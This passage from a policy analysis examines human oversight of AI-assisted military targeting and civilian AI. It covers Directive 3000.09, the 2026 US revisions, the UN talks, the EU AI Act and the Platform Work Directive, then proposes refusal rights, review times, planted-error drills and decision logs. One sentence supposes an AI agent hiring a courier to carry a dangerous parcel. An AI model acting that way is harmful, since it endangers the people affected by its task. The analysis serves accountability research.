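The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version issued that January, requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty mainly concerns design and does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive binds only the Pentagon and its forces, so manufacturers have to comply only if their contracts require it.

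Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. American officials have defended the flexible wording because the right amount of judgement differs between, for example, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone over a town. This is reasonable, but a commander who allowed 20 seconds per target could also call that appropriate, and the directive provides no figure or test for disputing it.

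The directive is more specific about consoles and training. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, give "transparent feedback on system status" and make clear how to switch functions on and off. A display that met this standard should have shown *Gettysburg*'s new watch that the ship's IFF was failing. The services must also certify operators' training and periodically check that crews and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions.

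Three senior officials must also approve some weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Whether a weapon needs their approval depends largely on what its operator does.

| Type of weapon | What the person does | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack that the weapon begins | Not for defending bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other equipment; otherwise usually yes |
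| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects targets | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |

The exemption for defensive systems probably covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do, although crews using those systems have fired on friendly aircraft. A ship under missile attack needs a system that can react faster than its crew, so the navy has good reason to use one. But the senior review would take place years earlier, when nobody is under attack, so the need for speed is a poor reason to skip it. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement and testing.

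The Pentagon enforces the directive itself. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no penalty for breaking its rules. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the rules or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials have rejected a weapon.

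The directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, which probably leaves out Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software-run process leading from detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. The directive's requirements for testing, displays and training would then apply to it. But as long as a commander selects the targets, the system would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval, so the Pentagon would also have to change that exemption to require approval.

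### The revisions of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders faster adoption of AI. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the secretary has issued the update. Yearly reviews could quickly incorporate the lessons of Minab, but they also give each administration regular chances to loosen the rules.

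The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. Its passage on accountability does not mention civilians or allied crews whom American forces kill by mistake, although the introduction presents AI as a way to reduce harm to civilians.

Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases that begin with a targeting recommendation, which the 2023 text barely covers. He also warned that an adversary could deliberately cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, and he doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze such risks.

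The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees others in which AI initiates them while people monitor. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the usual names for these arrangements, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". They differ most when the person is overloaded and does nothing, because the strike then goes ahead only with a human on the loop.

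A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That could be true now, since the doctrine's passage is about the future. The doctrine says that relying on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It also has new material on limiting civilian harm, though Hegseth had already cut most of the staff who did that work.

### The UN talks

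No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

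The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. For now, there are no new duties to enforce.

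Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in October. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, which suggests that the main obstacle is political rather than technical.

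Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for this. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons, but it could stop companies in other countries from supplying the weapons and make using them more embarrassing.

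Even a strict treaty might not affect target lists, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and people approved the lists used in Gaza and Iran. Much depends on how negotiators define human control. Spending 20 seconds on each name would not qualify if control requires enough information, time and power to decide. If control requires only a signature, a treaty could end up approving such brief reviews.

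### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed civilian rules on oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as certain AI tools for policing, border control or hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

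Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also follow the maker's instructions and keep each system's automatic logs for at least six months. National authorities enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

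Armed forces are exempt from these requirements because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An air force could therefore use AI to decide whom to bomb without appointing the trained overseers required of a police force that used similar software to assess whether a suspect was likely to offend. Governments wanted to keep defence under national control, but only some have comparable rules of their own.

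Even the civilian duties have not started. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates. The delay gives companies time to prepare but puts off the first rulings on what effective oversight requires.

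Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could provide a clear display and a stop button, and the person using them might still accept nearly every mistake.

### Couriers and drivers directed by software

Some civilians take instructions from software all day. A delivery app may assign a courier a job, time him and suspend his account if he is late. If he rides through a red light to save a minute and hits a pedestrian, the app's deadline helped cause the injury. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with this kind of pressure.

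The directive requires states to impose rules on digital labour platforms, the companies that organise such work. A platform must assess the risks its automated systems create for workers, including the risk of accidents, and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on them. It must have enough trained staff to oversee automated decisions, and must let those staff overrule the software. It may not dismiss or discipline them for overruling it. The same protection would be useful to an officer in a military targeting cell.

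Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The rules on human review also cover self-employed workers, but the safety duties cover only people in an employment relationship. A platform could try to avoid the safety duties by arguing that its couriers are self-employed, although the directive makes that argument harder to win.

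Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover for breaking the rules on automated decisions, and national labour law covers other breaches. But the directive does not normally bind a private company until a state has written it into national law. States have until 2 December 2026 to do this, and it is unclear how many of the 27 will meet the deadline. The European Commission can take late states to court, but this may not help couriers much in the meantime.

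The directive gives the pedestrian no rights, so they have to rely on ordinary traffic and liability law. It also places no duties on customers, so it would not directly restrain an AI agent that hired a courier to carry a dangerous parcel. RentAHuman might count as a labour platform if its software organises the work, but probably not if it only carries advertisements.

### Whether approval shows control

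The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. The commission is a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that can hold hearings but does not write laws. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that witnesses at the hearing, on 16 September 2026, argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make.

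An approval button records only that somebody pressed it. Whether that person had control depends on what he would have done with a bad target, and even the share of targets that reviewers reject does not reveal this:

share rejected = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the share of entries that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct entries that they reject by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that *f* is zero. If 1 per cent of entries are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, they reject 0.9 per cent of the list. If 9 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch only 10 per cent of them, they also reject 0.9 per cent. The careful reviewers let through 1 mistake per 1,000 entries and the careless ones 81, yet their records look the same.

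In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued more broadly against relying on human approval. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms as these policies require, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and judge its accuracy poorly.

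Green also argues that such policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not defend a system on its merits can justify it by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If the system then causes harm, the agency and the company can blame that person, so the policy in effect creates Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would require an agency to show beforehand that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports its proposed oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

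Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails mostly when organisations design it badly. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and the right intentions. An exhausted officer who sees only a summary lacks at least the information and the self-control, and his employer could provide both.

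Some experiments support the reply. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before they relied on an AI's advice. In one, people had to decide before they saw the advice, and in others they had to wait or ask for it. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. However, Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still deferred to the robot. A design that works for one task may fail in another, so it needs to be tested for each task.

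Green and his critics both want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree about what should happen until someone has it. For target lists, Green's answer is better, because a bad approval can kill people and no armed force is known to have published the share of bad targets that its reviewers catch. But an armed force that gives up the software should test its unaided staff in the same way, since they also pick wrong targets.

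### A right to refuse and time to decide

Units can improve their own practice without a treaty. An article on The Cove offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include any. Units could start some of the measures below themselves, but others need money or legislation.

A protected right to refuse changes what an operator risks by speaking up. Suppose he thinks only of his career. He will then refuse a target if

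*p* > *C* / (*A* + *C*),

where *p* is the chance that the target is wrong, *C* is the cost to his career of refusing a good target, and *A* is the cost of approving a bad one. If refusing a good target costs him ten times as much, he will refuse only when he is more than 91 per cent sure that the target is wrong. If protection makes the two costs equal, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, which is still far too high for a building that may be a school. Most people also have a conscience and would refuse sooner, but their incentives should not push them the other way.

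There is little direct evidence on how well such protection works. The Platform Work Directive's version is too new to have produced results. American aviation has long offered similar protection to pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. That encourages people to disclose errors, but it does not show that they would stop an attack.

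If operators have a right to refuse, some real targets will escape, and some operators may refuse out of laziness or fear. An armed force could limit both problems by requiring a short written reason for each refusal and sending the target to a reviewer who does not know who refused it.

A minimum review time would prevent reviewers from approving a target after only 20 seconds. The software could keep the approval button inactive for a set period, or a rule could limit how many targets one person may approve in a shift. The evidence that delay alone helps is weak. Extra seconds hardly changed how responsible Salatino's participants felt, and a bored reviewer could read his messages until the button became active. The rule would work better if the reviewer had to open a recent image or search another database before approving.

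Requiring reviewers to check every target takes more staff or more time. A commander with more targets than his reviewers could check would have to add reviewers, allow more days or shorten the list. He would have to make that choice openly instead of letting his staff save time by skipping checks. Missile crews cannot use such a rule because they must decide before the incoming missile arrives.

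### Second sources and fault warnings

A second source helps to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose that two sources each make a mistake in a share *e* of cases, and that the second merely repeats the first in a share *c* of cases. Then

chance that both are wrong = *e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *e*].

If two sources are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and are fully independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. If the second source repeats the first in a fifth of cases, both are wrong in 1.2 per cent, nearly five times as often. Two batteries that suffer the same interference, or two databases that copied the same old record, may therefore provide much less confirmation than they seem to.

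Adding a second person may not provide an independent check. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches separately, which prevents one from simply agreeing with the other, but both may still be relying on the same poor photograph.

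Getting information from an independent source costs money and sometimes leads to deaths. An air force may need another aircraft to photograph a building, and a target may leave in the meantime. These drawbacks are usually small for a fixed building that has been on a list for years. When a missile is a minute away, there may be no second source unless somebody has already connected the battery to a radar plane.

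Fault warnings are meant to help a crew know when to distrust the machine. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who were also shown the aid's confidence level from moment to moment were more likely than the others to reverse their response when its advice was wrong, and they stalled less often. A similar display could show that IFF replies have been missing for an hour, or that a target's record is nine years old.

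Warnings are fairly easy to add, but people stop reading them if there are too many. The radiation machine's operators learned to press P to continue past them, and CNN's sources said officials ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence before Minab. The few serious faults should therefore stop the process. An entry with a very old record could stay off the commander's list until someone attached a recent image, unless a named officer overruled the block and gave a reason. Even that would fail if officers overruled blocks routinely, so someone would have to count how often they did.

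### Drills with planted errors

Airport security offers a model for testing whether people catch rare mistakes. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. Screeners need the practice because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), reported in *Nature*, volunteers searched images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

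Planting machine errors in training also seems to help people who supervise automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not eliminate insufficient checking. In the study of two-person crews, people trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events. Experiencing or learning about specific errors appears more useful than a general warning, which did little for the students in Skitka's earlier study.

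A drill can also measure how often a team misses errors, which an approval record cannot, because the trainers know which entries are wrong. A reliable estimate takes many planted errors. If a team catches all 30, its true miss rate could still be close to 10 per cent, since a team that misses 1 error in 10 has about a 4 per cent chance of catching 30 in a row. If it catches all of 300, the equivalent upper limit is about 1 per cent. Few units have time for a drill that long, but an armed force could combine the results of many teams.

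The drills would take staff away from other work, and crews who meet an error every few minutes might learn to distrust a system that is usually right. Trainers should therefore count how often crews reject correct targets as well as how often they approve wrong ones, and should tell crews how common real errors are. Airports can plant errors in live screening, but a targeting cell should plant them only in exercises, because missing one in live work could lead to a strike. Patriot trainees already practise incidents like those of 2003, so the idea is not new to armed forces.

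### Logs and inquiries

A useful decision log records what the screen displayed, how old the data were, what the reviewer opened, how long he took and what he decided. Without one, investigators must rely on memory, and the BFU could not have reconstructed the last minute at Überlingen without the recorders. A log may also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But if superiors use the log only to count targets per hour, they will encourage staff to stop checking.

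Detailed logs are cheap to store, but they could help an enemy who stole them, and operators may feel that their employer is watching every click. Logging only operators' actions could also be unfair, because the log would show that an operator approved a school as a target in 20 seconds but not that a colonel had demanded 1,000 targets by morning. Armed forces should therefore also log orders, changes to thresholds, test results and software updates. Somebody outside the unit should hold the copies so that a commander under investigation does not control the evidence.

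Inquiries need to trace a decision back to the people who set the conditions for it. After a mistaken strike, for example, investigators would ask who accepted the software, what its tests had shown, who decided how many people would review the target list, and who knew that records were out of date. They would need the power to obtain contracts and test data from the software's maker. Without that power, they will tend to blame the crew, whose actions are the easiest to establish.

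The evidence for such inquiries comes mostly from civil aviation. After Überlingen, the investigators looked beyond the controller and the pilots, and ICAO changed its rules on TCAS. It is hard to prove how many collisions this prevented, but disciplining a controller would not have corrected the rules. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy likewise had to correct the Aegis software, because a better captain would have had the same faulty system.

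Broad inquiries are slow and expensive, and they can spread blame so widely that nobody feels responsible. International rules address part of this problem by keeping air accident investigations separate from proceedings to establish blame or liability. Armed forces could likewise hold one inquiry that protects witnesses' testimony and aims to prevent a repeat, and another that decides on discipline or prosecution. The families of the dead may resent protected testimony, especially if the second inquiry finds nobody at fault.

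Military secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing some details of a weapon would help an enemy. Judges or members of parliament with security clearance could read the full file and check whether each deletion from the public version was justified. The delay over the Minab report suggests that someone other than the officials under examination should also decide when the public version appears. A law could require publication within, say, a year of the incident, unless a judge approves an extension.
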